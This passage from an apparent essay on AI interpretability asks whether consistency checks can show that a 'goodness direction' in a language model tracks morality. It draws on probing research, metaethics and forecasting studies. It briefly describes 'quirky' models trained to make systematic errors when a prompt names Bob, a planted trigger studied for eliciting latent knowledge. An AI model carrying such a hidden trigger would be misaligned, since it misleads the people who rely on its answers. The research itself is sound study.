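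The rival directions used for comparison should resemble goodness. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya checked that their moral direction didn't predict the sizes of animals or the wetness of weather, but few people would confuse those with goodness. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes a closer rival, a direction that separates text in an AI assistant's voice from neutral text. This direction is nearly perpendicular to the directions for individual moral concerns, yet its projection onto a three-dimensional moral subspace is 0.51, just below the range for moral directions. Without this comparison, a tester might treat a projection of 0.51 as evidence of moral content.

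Reblitz-Richardson built a matched set of non-moral concepts for comparison. The directions for six moral concerns had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, while the directions for the non-moral concepts averaged 0.013. The moral directions therefore share something that the non-moral ones lack, but Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether it is morality or emotional charge. Testing emotional but non-moral texts, such as ones about storms and birthdays, could help to decide.

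### The precedent of Contrast-Consistent Search

The best-studied attempt to find a concept through its formal features is *Contrast-Consistent Search* (CCS), the method that Burns and colleagues used to look for truth. It first subtracts the average activations for all the "Yes" versions from those for each "Yes" version, x⁺, and does the same for the "No" versions, x⁻, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then looks for a probe p that minimises the average over all questions of

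[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second keeps them from both being 0.5. If p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Swapping the two numbers, so that p(x⁺) = 0.2 and p(x⁻) = 0.9, gives 0.05 again, which is the same sign ambiguity as with −w. Burns and colleagues describe a way to resolve it without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so the statement joining them with "and" must be false. The side where the probe puts this joint statement is therefore the false side. Morality has no equally simple rule, because doing one good thing and one bad thing may be good or bad overall. But one easy judgment, such as that comforting a crying child is better than mocking one, would be enough to orient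 a goodness direction.

Choosing the better orientation after the fact makes any probe look more accurate. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, found an average accuracy of 63.9% for probes with random weights, 71.1% for CCS and 86.7% for probes trained on labels. CCS is therefore 21.1 points above 50% but only 7.2 points above random weights.

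Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the CCS loss. They also proved that, under a version of the loss that treats both answers symmetrically, any CCS probe can be converted into one that gives arbitrary answers with the same loss. When they added "Banana" to the end of half their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest, accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes classified prompts perfectly by the added word. CCS also agreed closely with a standard method that ignores consistency and picks the direction along which the pairs differ most, so the consistency condition seems to have contributed little.

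Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have similar trouble. Models need to represent what people believe to predict what they write, and a person's beliefs are largely consistent. A direction for the views of a political group or a religion could therefore satisfy any rule that truth satisfies. Similarly, a direction for a society's moral code could satisfy any rule that goodness satisfies, since such a code can be coherent.

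Researchers have since tried several repairs:

- **Removing distractions.** Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, grouped similar pairs and normalised each group separately. This removes features that both members of a pair share, such as an added word. With random words in the prompts, the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B rose from 53% to 77%. They say that the method can't separate what a model knows from what it simulates a character as knowing.
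- **Changing the loss.** A different loss raised the average accuracy in the experiments by Fry and colleagues from 71.1% to 75.6%, although they needed labels to tune it. They conclude that the contrasting pairs, and not the particular loss, explain why CCS works.
- **Adding ranking rules.** Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, replaced negation with constraints on how items compare. Their probes ranked items at least as well as direct prompts did.

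Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They fitted probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. CCS recovered 54% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, while a probe trained with labels on the same kind of pairs recovered 75%. When they fitted CCS to all the questions, including Bob's, it recovered only 15%.

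In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) adapted CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Their *contradiction index* is high when a probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Suppose a probe assigns 0.9 to agreement with the safe statement and 0.1 to agreement with the harmful one, so disagreement gets 0.1 and 0.9. The index is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A probe that favours the harmful statement by the same margin also gets 0.18. Sadiekh and colleagues call this second pattern "harm-aligned", meaning consistent but in the undesired direction. They can tell the two patterns apart only because they know which statement is harmful.

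Testing a direction is less risky than searching for one. CCS picks whichever probe best satisfies its rules, so it tends to pick up any prominent feature that satisfies them. If a researcher finds a moral direction by another method and only then applies the checks, it is at least slightly surprising if the direction passes. That advantage disappears if the researcher tries hundreds of directions and keeps the most consistent.

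### Moral content, judgement or the word "morally"

In November 2026, Liga and colleagues published the most thorough attempt so far to separate moral content inside language models from features that can be mistaken for it. For example, the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" concerns a moral matter, calls for a verdict on someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A part of the model that affects the answer might respond to any of these.

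Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a word or two. Some pairs differ morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others differ by a standard of prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence, such as verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it. The rest describe things such as a harvest and involve no judgment of anyone's conduct. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and Liga and colleagues kept the 227 that the annotators understood as intended. The researchers showed each pair to 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in prompts ending in "is morally" or just "is".

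To find which parts of a model affect its verdict, they tested individual *attention heads*, components that bring in information from earlier words. They ran the worse phrase but replaced one head's output with its output on the better phrase. If the verdict changes, that head carries some of the difference between the phrases. They had already picked ten heads per model that affected moral answers in an earlier set of pairs. On the new pairs, these heads carried about the same share of the effect for moral differences as for differences in prudence or manners. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it.

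The heads' role doesn't depend on judging conduct. They carried the same share without the word "morally", for phrases in which something good or bad simply happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle.

Liga and colleagues subtracted the average activations for unacceptable phrases from those for acceptable ones, once using only moral pairs and once using only pairs about other norms. The cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.72 to 0.94. Adding a direction built from the non-moral norms made every model's verdicts more favourable on moral, non-moral and descriptive phrases. A "goodness direction" found by subtracting averages could therefore be a direction for evaluation in general. Such a direction would also pass all three checks, since a foolish act stays equally foolish when someone rewords the report or swaps the people in it.

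The researchers also found a separate effect of the word "morally" using *sparse autoencoders*, which approximate a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features. The features that had seemed to separate moral from neutral prompts responded mostly to the last word. When "morally" ended the prompt, a phrase about a harvest activated them 70 to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. Without the word, even moral phrases barely activated them. Anyone fitting a direction should check that such words don't appear on only one side of the comparison.

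These results don't show that the models lack moral information. When asked to complete "is a matter of", they picked the annotators' standard for 81 to 92% of phrases. In seven of the eight models tested, removing or exchanging a direction associated with moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11%, and other verdicts less or not at all. The models could also tell apart phrases with almost the same wording, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and driving off without fastening your own, where only the first endangers someone else. The evidence comes from short English phrases and fairly small models, so larger models might have more specialised mechanisms for moral judgement.

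A tester can borrow a control from Liga and colleagues, who worried that heads chosen on moral pairs would favour moral pairs just because of how they were chosen. They repeated the selection with non-moral pairs and found at least as much bias when "morally" was absent. For a goodness direction, the equivalent is to fit a second direction on etiquette or prudence by the same method. If that second direction passes the moral checks as easily as w does, the checks provide little evidence about w.

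### Reading a failure

If w fails because equivalent texts score very differently on it, then w probably doesn't represent goodness. Another direction in the same model still might, so the tester can try other layers and fitting methods, using fresh pairs.

Alternatively, the model may represent goodness while w is only a rough estimate of it. Small training sets, such as those Reblitz-Richardson used, may leave the direction uncertain. To test for this, Reblitz-Richardson resampled the sentences and refit each probe 200 times, counting the original direction as stable if the new ones had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The representation may also be weak. Li and colleagues tried to recover a full ten-part profile of human moral judgements from activations, and the best of their models captured only 26% of the variance.

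Gaps between Ana's and Ben's scores that are positive about as often as negative suggest noise, which more data may reduce. If the finder named Ana gets the higher score in 290 of 300 swaps, the direction is biased and is responding to the names.

A pair may also fail because its two texts don't state the same facts. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) checked its rewritten scenarios with *embeddings*, vectors that place texts with similar meanings close together. The average similarity was 0.90 between a rewritten scenario and its original, and 0.27 between random pairings. This check catches rewrites that have changed the subject, but "found the wallet" and "stole the wallet" could also score as very similar. People should read the pairs with the largest gaps, mixed with ordinary pairs so that they don't know which are which.

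Finally, the principle may be false. This is most plausible for transitivity, since a cycle in a spectrum case may reflect the structure of value. It is much less plausible for the principle that two accurate descriptions of the same event should get the same score. A tester who doubts a principle in some class of cases should exclude those cases in advance, because it is too easy to find such doubts after a favourite direction has failed.

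A direction can also fail the checks because it copies human judgement faithfully. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, people chose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. When the description said that one programme would save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. When the description of the same programme said that 400 people would die, 22% preferred it. People's judgements also depend on the order in which they consider cases. People who have just considered pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley are less willing to approve of diverting a trolley with a switch than people who consider the switch first, and researchers have found such order effects even among professional philosophers.

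A direction that tracked people's actual reactions would therefore score "200 will be saved" above "400 will die", so it should fail the supervenience check on this pair. Some critics think people read the first phrase as "at least 200", which would make the pair faulty. A direction that passed on such pairs would match human judgement poorly, but it might be a better guide to goodness.

This lets testers use human data without trusting human verdicts. They can show people the same pairs and check whether the direction fails where people do, and by similar amounts. If so, the direction probably represents what people judge to be good. If it fails where people are consistent, as they were about misspelled reports of kidney donation, copying people can't explain the failure.

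### How much a pass should change our minds

An invented example shows how to weigh the result. Suppose a tester starts with a probability of 0.20 that w represents goodness and 0.80 that it represents some rival. A goodness direction would pass the checks 90% of the time, failing occasionally because of noise or faulty pairs. Rivals would pass 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of goodness after a pass is

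(0.20 × 0.9) / (0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 0.27

and after a failure it is

(0.20 × 0.1) / (0.20 × 0.1 + 0.80 × 0.4) = 0.02 / 0.34 ≈ 0.06

A goodness direction is only 1.5 times as likely as a rival to pass, but a rival is four times as likely as a goodness direction to fail, so a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass.

Repeated passes may not make it more likely that a direction represents goodness, because an average pass rate of 60% can include two kinds of rival. Suppose half of the rivals, such as legality and the number of people harmed, always pass, while the other half, such as tone, pass 20% of the time. One pass still gives a probability of goodness of 0.27. Three passes rule out almost all of the second kind but none of the first, so the probability stays at about 0.27. If every test were independent, three passes would raise it to 0.46.

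Using better pairs helps more than repeating the test, as long as the pairs target rivals that can fail. If the tester varies the tone and persona, and this lowers the rivals' overall pass rate from 60% to 30%, a single pass raises the probability that the direction represents goodness to 0.43. But rewording the texts or swapping the people in them can't rule out a direction that represents the number of people harmed, because that number is the same in both texts.

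## Consistent evaluators with abhorrent values

A direction that counts the people an act harms passes these checks whether it scores harm as bad or as good. Moral philosophers have long argued about imaginary people who value harm and whose judgements are appalling but perfectly consistent. If such people are possible, we can't infer good values from consistency alone.

### The Nazi who would condemn himself

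On Hare's view, someone who says that all Jews ought to be killed also prescribes that he himself be killed if he were Jewish. In *Freedom and Reason*, Hare imagines telling a Nazi that his real parents were Jews. Most Nazis would protest and then have to give up the principle. A fanatic could answer that he and his family should go to the camps too.

Hare conceded in 1963 that logic can't refute someone who accepts a murderous principle even when it requires his own murder. He took comfort in thinking that such people are extremely rare, because hardly anyone who clearly imagined their own murder would accept it. But their rarity is a fact about human psychology, and it doesn't carry over to a goodness direction, which has no fear for itself that could count against a murderous principle.

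Richard Chappell argues in *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008) that the fanatic is making a moral judgement, because his willingness to universalize distinguishes him from an *amoralist*. The fanatic sticks to a universal principle, which an opportunist who wants other people dead but not himself doesn't have.

### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

The best-known case is Caligula in Gibbard's *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), whose only policy is to make others suffer as much as possible. He is "ideally coherent", so his judgements never conflict and he picks effective means to his end.

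Sharon Street accepts that this Caligula has good reason to torture people. She is a *constructivist* about reasons. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes her definition, on which a fact is a reason for someone if the judgement that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. Caligula's judgement that he has reason to torture withstands this scrutiny because torture fits everything else he values. According to *Constructivism in Metaethics*, an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, constructivists of this kind find nothing alarming in the resulting relativism. We can still condemn Caligula and lock him up for reasons of our own, but we can't show him that he has made a mistake by his own standards.

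Street calls such characters "ideally coherent eccentrics." In 2009 she defended one of the oddest, a man Derek Parfit had invented as an example of plain irrationality. The man cares about pain normally, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday.

Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes Street's defence, which distinguishes two versions of the man. In one, his indifference ends at midnight, when Tuesday begins, so Monday's self books an agonizing operation that Tuesday's self tries to cancel. In the other, the indifference lasts through Tuesday. Street suggests that he might then regard his pain with the detachment of a Buddhist monk on hot coals, and hardly suffer from it. Once we picture him in this detail, he no longer seems obviously irrational.

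Chappell objects that the detached man isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, because he doesn't suffer on Tuesdays. To find out what he cares about, we can offer him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, and make sure that his detachment won't help him, perhaps by convincing him on Tuesday that it is Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses the intense suffering, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit supposed.

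This is the better test of indifference to Tuesdays as such. But if Chappell is right that the man who chooses intense suffering is irrational, the fault lies in what he cares about, and we wouldn't find it by looking for conflicts between his judgements.

### Checking them against the three features

Each of these evaluators can follow a simple scoring rule. For the man who ignores Tuesdays, the table uses the version in which he stays indifferent throughout Tuesday.

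| Evaluator | What makes an outcome or act better | Supervenience | Universalizability | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanatic | Fewer Jews survive | Passes: ancestry and survival are descriptive facts | Passes: he applies the rule to himself | Passes: he ranks by a number |
| Caligula | Others suffer more | Passes: suffering is a descriptive fact | Passes: anyone in his position has the same reason | Passes: he ranks by an amount |
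| Man who ignores Tuesdays | Less suffering on the other six days | Passes: the day is a descriptive fact | Passes: everyone's Tuesdays count for nothing | Passes: he ranks by an amount |

Caligula can satisfy universalizability even though he wants *others* to suffer and might not welcome his own torture. The rule "Each person ought to make others suffer" names no particular person, because "others" refers back to whoever is acting, just as "one's own child" does. If he doesn't want his victims to follow that rule, he can restrict it to people with values like his, which is also a qualitative condition.

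Universalizability also excludes basic reasons that refer to a particular people or time. A Nazi who cares about descent from one historical people breaks this rule. A man who cares about Tuesdays perhaps breaks it too, since our weeks continue a count that began on some particular day. Both can comply without making their principles any more attractive, by restating them in general terms. The Nazi can describe the customs and beliefs of the ancestors he has in mind, and the other man can refer to the second working day of the local week.

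Following the approach of Haas, May and colleagues, a tester could change only the weekday in a story. This would catch the man who ignores Tuesdays, but only because the tester assumes that weekdays don't matter morally. He thinks they do, and his view is consistent with supervenience, universalizability and transitivity.

### Why consistency leaves the verdicts open

The cases support a short argument:

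1. Supervenience, universalizability and transitivity constrain only how verdicts relate to one another.
2. Many incompatible sets of verdicts satisfy all three constraints.
3. Therefore, satisfying them doesn't select the correct set.

The first premise follows from the definitions, since all three principles are consistency rules and none implies that any single act is good or bad.

Counting the possible rankings of ten cases illustrates the second premise. If the cases all differ qualitatively, neither supervenience nor universalizability requires any two of them to get the same verdict. A judge can rank them from best to worst in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, all of them transitive. If one case is comforting a child and another is torturing one, exactly half of these rankings put the torture above the comforting.

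Consistency still matters if the conclusion is right, because an inconsistent judge is wrong somewhere. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find another formal requirement that the fanatic and Caligula break.

We could require values, like scientific theories, to be simple and avoid arbitrary exceptions. This would count against ignoring pain on Tuesdays, but not against Caligula, whose single aim is as simple and general as the aim of preventing suffering.

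### Attempts to get content from form

Hare came to think that the fanatic makes a mistake after all. In *Moral Thinking*, he argues roughly as follows. When I make a moral judgement, I prescribe the same treatment for the case in which I occupy my victim's position and have my victim's preferences. To know what I am prescribing, I have to imagine that position fully. If I do, I will acquire a preference, as strong as my victim's, about what should happen to me there. I then have to balance everyone's preferences as if they were all mine, which amounts to a form of utilitarianism. A Nazi's hatred of Jews would be one preference to weigh against all those of his victims. If it were strong enough to outweigh them, the theory would imply that he should act on it, but Hare thought that nobody's hatred is that strong.

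Chappell rejects the step from imagining a preference to acquiring it. These two claims are different:

- If I were in that situation, I would want to be spared.
- I now want to be spared if I am ever in that situation.

The fanatic can accept that he would feel terribly wronged if he were Jewish, but insist that his preferences would then be misguided and should carry no weight. Hare knew that recognizing those preferences is different from giving them weight, but held that anyone who fully appreciated what they would feel would come to give them weight. Chappell's counterexample is to imagine having racist preferences ourselves. Most of us don't want those preferences satisfied. We would rather that someone exposed our racist selves to people who might change their minds.

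A defender of Hare could reply that anyone who ignores some preferences hasn't genuinely universalized. But then "universalize" already means "count all preferences equally", which builds utilitarianism into the definition. Peter Singer instead defends Hare by appealing to his non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements don't describe facts. On that view, the fanatic can't claim that his ideal is objectively better than his victims' preferences. Chappell answers that, on Hare's own view, the fanatic never needed to claim this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later philosophers are unlikely to accept that Hare's theory is logically valid.

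Other philosophers start from agency, which Caligula can't disown as easily as sympathy. In his 1978 book *Reason and Morality*, Alan Gewirth argued that everyone who acts regards the purpose of the action as good. Achieving any purpose requires freedom and basic well-being, so agents must regard their own as necessary goods, and must therefore claim a right to them. Their only ground for the claim is that they are agents with purposes, so they must grant every other agent the same right or contradict themselves. On this argument, Caligula contradicts himself whenever he acts, because torture violates that right.

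The last inference is a legitimate use of universalizability, but critics, including MacIntyre, attack the move from needing something to having a right to it. Caligula can say that he needs his freedom and will fight anyone who tries to take it, without claiming that they would *wrong* him by taking it. If he claims no right, universalizability commits him only to the observation that other people need their freedom too, which he already knows and exploits.

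*The Sources of Normativity* (Korsgaard 1992) begins with valuing instead of needing. As *Constructivism in Metaethics* summarizes the argument, things have value because we confer it on them when we choose our ends after reflection. Anyone who values anything must therefore value the capacity to confer value, which Korsgaard calls *humanity*, and must value it in others too. A Mafioso may live by a strict code of loyalty, but on this view he can't justify his conduct by principles that everyone could share, so he fails as a rational agent, as Caligula would.

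Some critics think the argument works only if humanity really is valuable, independently of what anyone thinks, which is the kind of claim Korsgaard set out to do without. Others deny that the condition of a thing's value must itself be valuable. A firefighter's rescue is worth something only because there is a fire, but that doesn't make the fire good. Similarly, our capacity for choice might give other things value and have none itself. Korsgaard also has to explain why valuing my own humanity should commit me to valuing yours. She answers that reasons are public by nature, like the meanings of words. But Caligula could accept that we can all *understand* his reasons and deny that we all *share* them.

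Korsgaard responds to the worry about conditions by arguing that some principles are built into being an agent. A house has to shelter people, and a builder who ignores that standard isn't building a house. David Enoch replied on behalf of a sceptic who asks why he should be an agent at all. If agents by definition respect humanity, the sceptic can be a "shmagent" instead, who is just like an agent except that he doesn't respect humanity. Showing that Caligula isn't an agent under this definition doesn't give him a reason to become one.

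In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith proposed instead that something is desirable if everyone would want it once their desires were immune to reasoned criticism. He argued that such people would end up with the same desires. This agreement would have to include every possible reasoner, not just everyone who exists. If all existing people happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would be an accident, since other possible people might all agree on something else.

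In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) calls this attempt a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each revise their beliefs and desires until they fit together. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, and Shcanlon becomes a contractualist, who judges acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each finds satisfying grounds for rejecting the other's premises. Smith's earlier view implies that they would have agreed if they had reasoned perfectly, so at least one of them must have started from bad premises. But we would have to know what is desirable to identify those premises, and we were supposed to learn that from the convergence of ideal reasoners. In 1994 Smith blamed such failures to agree on group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now accepts that he couldn't define either without assuming which values ideal reasoners would reach.

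Smith still tries to derive morality from something more basic. He now argues that *agent*, like *parasite*, is a kind with its own standard of success, so we can rank agents from best to worst without any moral assumptions. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) derives two moral principles from the nature of agency, one similar to a principle of duty and the other to a principle about producing good consequences. The two have to be weighed against each other. Enoch's sceptic will ask why he should care about being a good agent. The comparison with parasites doesn't help answer him, because it isn't good to be an excellent parasite.

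Defenders have answers to most of these objections, so one of the arguments may work. Even then, the three label-free checks would not be sufficient, because Hare, Gewirth, Korsgaard and Smith all add claims about imagination, rights, the source of value or the standards of agency to supervenience, universalizability and transitivity. If Korsgaard is right, Caligula is incoherent, but a tester who rewords his cases, swaps the people in them and looks for cycles will find nothing wrong.

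If form doesn't supply the content of people's values, something else has to explain why most people aren't Caligula. Street argues that people start from similar values because they share a human nature. Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, adds that much of what guides action is neither pure reason nor a person's particular values. Someone who waits in a queue at a museum has learned the norm so deeply that pushing ahead never occurs to them. Bodies matter too, because someone who wants tea can't lift the cup by thought alone. Such features might help determine what people have reason to do, but they are contingent, and a language model acquires its starting points very differently.

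### Coherent beliefs can be false together

Epistemologists know a version of this problem. A well-plotted novel may contain no contradictions even though hardly any of it is true. Coherent thinkers may also differ in the standards by which they assess beliefs. Guardo describes a believer called Shannon who accepts what the evidence makes likely unless the conclusion would make her severely depressed. She is peculiar, but it would be hard to deny that she has beliefs.

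Still, coherence often seems to be evidence of truth. If two strangers separately tell the police that the getaway car was a green van, we tend to believe them. Suppose the odds were even before either spoke, and both give the same yes-or-no answer.

| The two witnesses | Probability that their shared answer is true |
|---|---|
| Independent, each right 80% of the time | 0.94 |
| Each right 80% of the time, but the second copies the first | 0.80 |
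| Independent, each right 50% of the time | 0.50 |
| Independent, each right 20% of the time | 0.06 |

The first row is the only one in which agreement raises the probability above what one witness would give. The witnesses in that row are independent, meaning that once we know the truth, knowing one witness's answer doesn't help us predict the other's. They are also partly reliable, meaning each does better than chance. If they did worse than chance, their agreement would be evidence that they were wrong.

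Even with independent and partly reliable witnesses, more coherence doesn't always mean more probable truth. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved this in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their model, each of n witnesses reports a different claim. Let aᵢ be the initial probability that exactly i of the claims are false. Let x be the probability that a witness reports a claim if it is false, divided by the probability that they report it if it is true. A smaller x means a more reliable witness. Once all the reports are in, the probability that every claim is true is

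P = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

If x = 1, the reports carry no information. The denominator then adds up to 1, and P equals a₀, the probability we started with.

This invented example compares two sets of three claims. Both sets have the same initial probability of being entirely true.

| | All true | One false | Two false | All false | P if x = 0.1 | P if x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
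| First set | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Second set | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.91 | 0.53 |

The first set is more likely to be true when the witnesses are very reliable, and the second is when they are less reliable. The order changes at x = 1/3. So whichever set we call more coherent, it is less probable at some level of reliability. Bovens and Hartmann conclude that no complete ranking of sets by coherence alone can guarantee that the more coherent set is more probable when everything else is equal. They settle for a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs uncompared.

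Erik Olsson reached a similar result in *Against Coherence* (2005). He considered two independent witnesses who give the same report and may be either fully reliable or guessing. He proved that even under these favourable conditions, greater coherence does not guarantee a higher probability of truth on any informative measure of coherence.

### A model as its own witness

We could treat the consistency of a model's moral judgements as evidence of their truth only if we assumed that the judgements were independent and partly reliable.

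A model's verdicts on two wordings of one story are clearly not independent, because they come from the same weights and the same training text. Whatever misleads the model about the first wording will probably mislead it about the second, as the tests by Cho and colleagues on ordinary language tasks suggest. The dependence becomes stronger if developers train the model to answer equivalent questions alike, because its answers then agree whether or not they are correct.

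Comparing several models helps less than it might seem to, because their developers draw on much of the same text. The people who wrote that text weren't independent of one another either. In a slaveholding society, a thousand sermons that call it theft to hide a fugitive may go back to a few influential authorities and a shared interest in keeping slaves, so they don't amount to a thousand independent pieces of evidence.

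It is harder to say whether the judgements are partly reliable. We can reasonably assume that a model does better than chance on clear cases, since most of the text it learned from condemns torture and praises rescue. This assumption is modest, but it relies on our own confidence that torture is wrong, and a label-free check was meant to avoid relying on moral verdicts like that. The assumption has much less support on questions where the training text may be mistaken. If a model learned the prejudices of its sources, it could be wrong about those questions more often than right, like the witnesses who are right 20% of the time. In that case, stronger agreement among its verdicts should make us believe them less.

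## Does consistency go with correctness in practice?

Consistent judgements can all be wrong, but consistency may still be good evidence of accuracy if the two usually go together in real models. Researchers can measure this only where they know the right answers, which in forecasting they can get by waiting to see what happens.

### Ten checks on forecasts

Fluri and colleagues had found that language models' forecasts often break the rules of probability. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked whether the forecasters that break these rules most are also the least accurate.

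They measured inconsistency by the profit it offers a trader. Suppose a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. In the market they imagine, a trader who moves a probability from p to q earns ln(q/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The trader's best plan is to move the two probabilities to about 45% and 55%, which earns the same amount whatever happens:

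V = −2 ln(√(0.5 × 0.4) + √(0.5 × 0.6)) ≈ 0.01

If the chances are 89% and 1%, their sum is also ten points off 100%, but V is about 0.06 because the measure penalizes the same gap more heavily near certainty.

They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so a lower score is better. They tested eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 questions based on news articles. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

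| Check | What should hold | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Pr(P) + Pr(not P) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, Pr(P) ≤ Pr(Q) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | Pr(P) + Pr(Q) = Pr(P or Q) + Pr(P and Q) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | Pr(P and Q) stays within the limits set by Pr(P) and Pr(Q) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
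| Or | Pr(P or Q) stays within the limits set by Pr(P) and Pr(Q) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | Pr(P or Q) = Pr(P) + Pr(Q and not P) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | Pr(P) × Pr(Q given P) = Pr(P and Q) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | Pr(P) is the weighted average of Pr(P given Q) and Pr(P given not Q) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

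The two conditional checks did well on both sets of questions, so their success probably isn't luck. The combined result is less impressive than it looks because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated at 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores, not far below the combined consistency measure's correlations. Paleka and colleagues also warn that they tested only a small range of forecasters.

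The paraphrase check is the closest to the supervenience test, and it predicted accuracy only weakly on the news questions. Raj and colleagues (2023), whom Paleka and colleagues cite, found little or no correlation between consistency across paraphrases and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

### Training on the test

Even if consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, making a forecaster more consistent may not improve its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini. Their *ArbitrageForecaster* writes questions related to the one it must answer, collects the model's forecasts for all of them, and replaces these with the consistent probabilities that the trader would choose. For example, forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite become 45% and 55%. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules it targeted,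 but didn't reliably make them more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

The models in that study are now old. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) suggested that AI forecasters might soon outperform humans. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best systems were competitive with expert human forecasters. But these systems' forecasts still contradict one another.

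Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a system forecasts a 40% chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance that the candidate wins by at least 5%. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% for both. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, moving to 45% improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been exactly right.

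They compared several ways of repairing the forecasts of GPT-5.1 with web search, using 1,587 questions whose outcomes were known.

| Method | Change in ordering violations | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −100% | −2.8% |
| Use a language model without further training | −100% | +4.0% |
| Train a small model on real outcomes as well as consistency | −83% | −9.3% |

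The first two methods removed every violation, but one made the forecasts more accurate and the other made them less accurate. We could not have identified the more accurate forecasts by checking the repaired ones for consistency. The third method left some violations but improved accuracy the most. The small model could read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts, and without that reasoning the improvement in the Brier score shrank to 2.7%.

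Consistency is evidence of accuracy when being accurate is one of the easier ways to be consistent. Training a model on a consistency check gives it another way to pass, which can make passing weaker evidence. In the earlier example, a pass raised the probability that a direction represents goodness from 20% to 27%. If training makes both goodness directions and their rivals pass 99% of the time, a pass leaves that probability at 20%.

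If a developer has trained a model to give paraphrased moral scenarios equal scores, a tester should also check it against a kind of consistency rule that played no part in training, because new paraphrases alone aren't a sufficient test. In the ArbitrageForecaster experiments, tests on rules left out of the correction showed that the improvement was narrow.

### Failing to find an inconsistency

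A model may also pass because the test can't detect its mistakes, as *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* shows. The researchers gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked both how much the person would pay for one item and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another.

The two kinds of answer should agree. For example, if a model answers that the person would pay $500 for one hotel room and $420 for another, and both cost $300, it should also answer that the second room would have to become $80 cheaper to match the first. The researchers asked each question 15 times and tested whether any assignment of dollar values to the items could reproduce the average answers.

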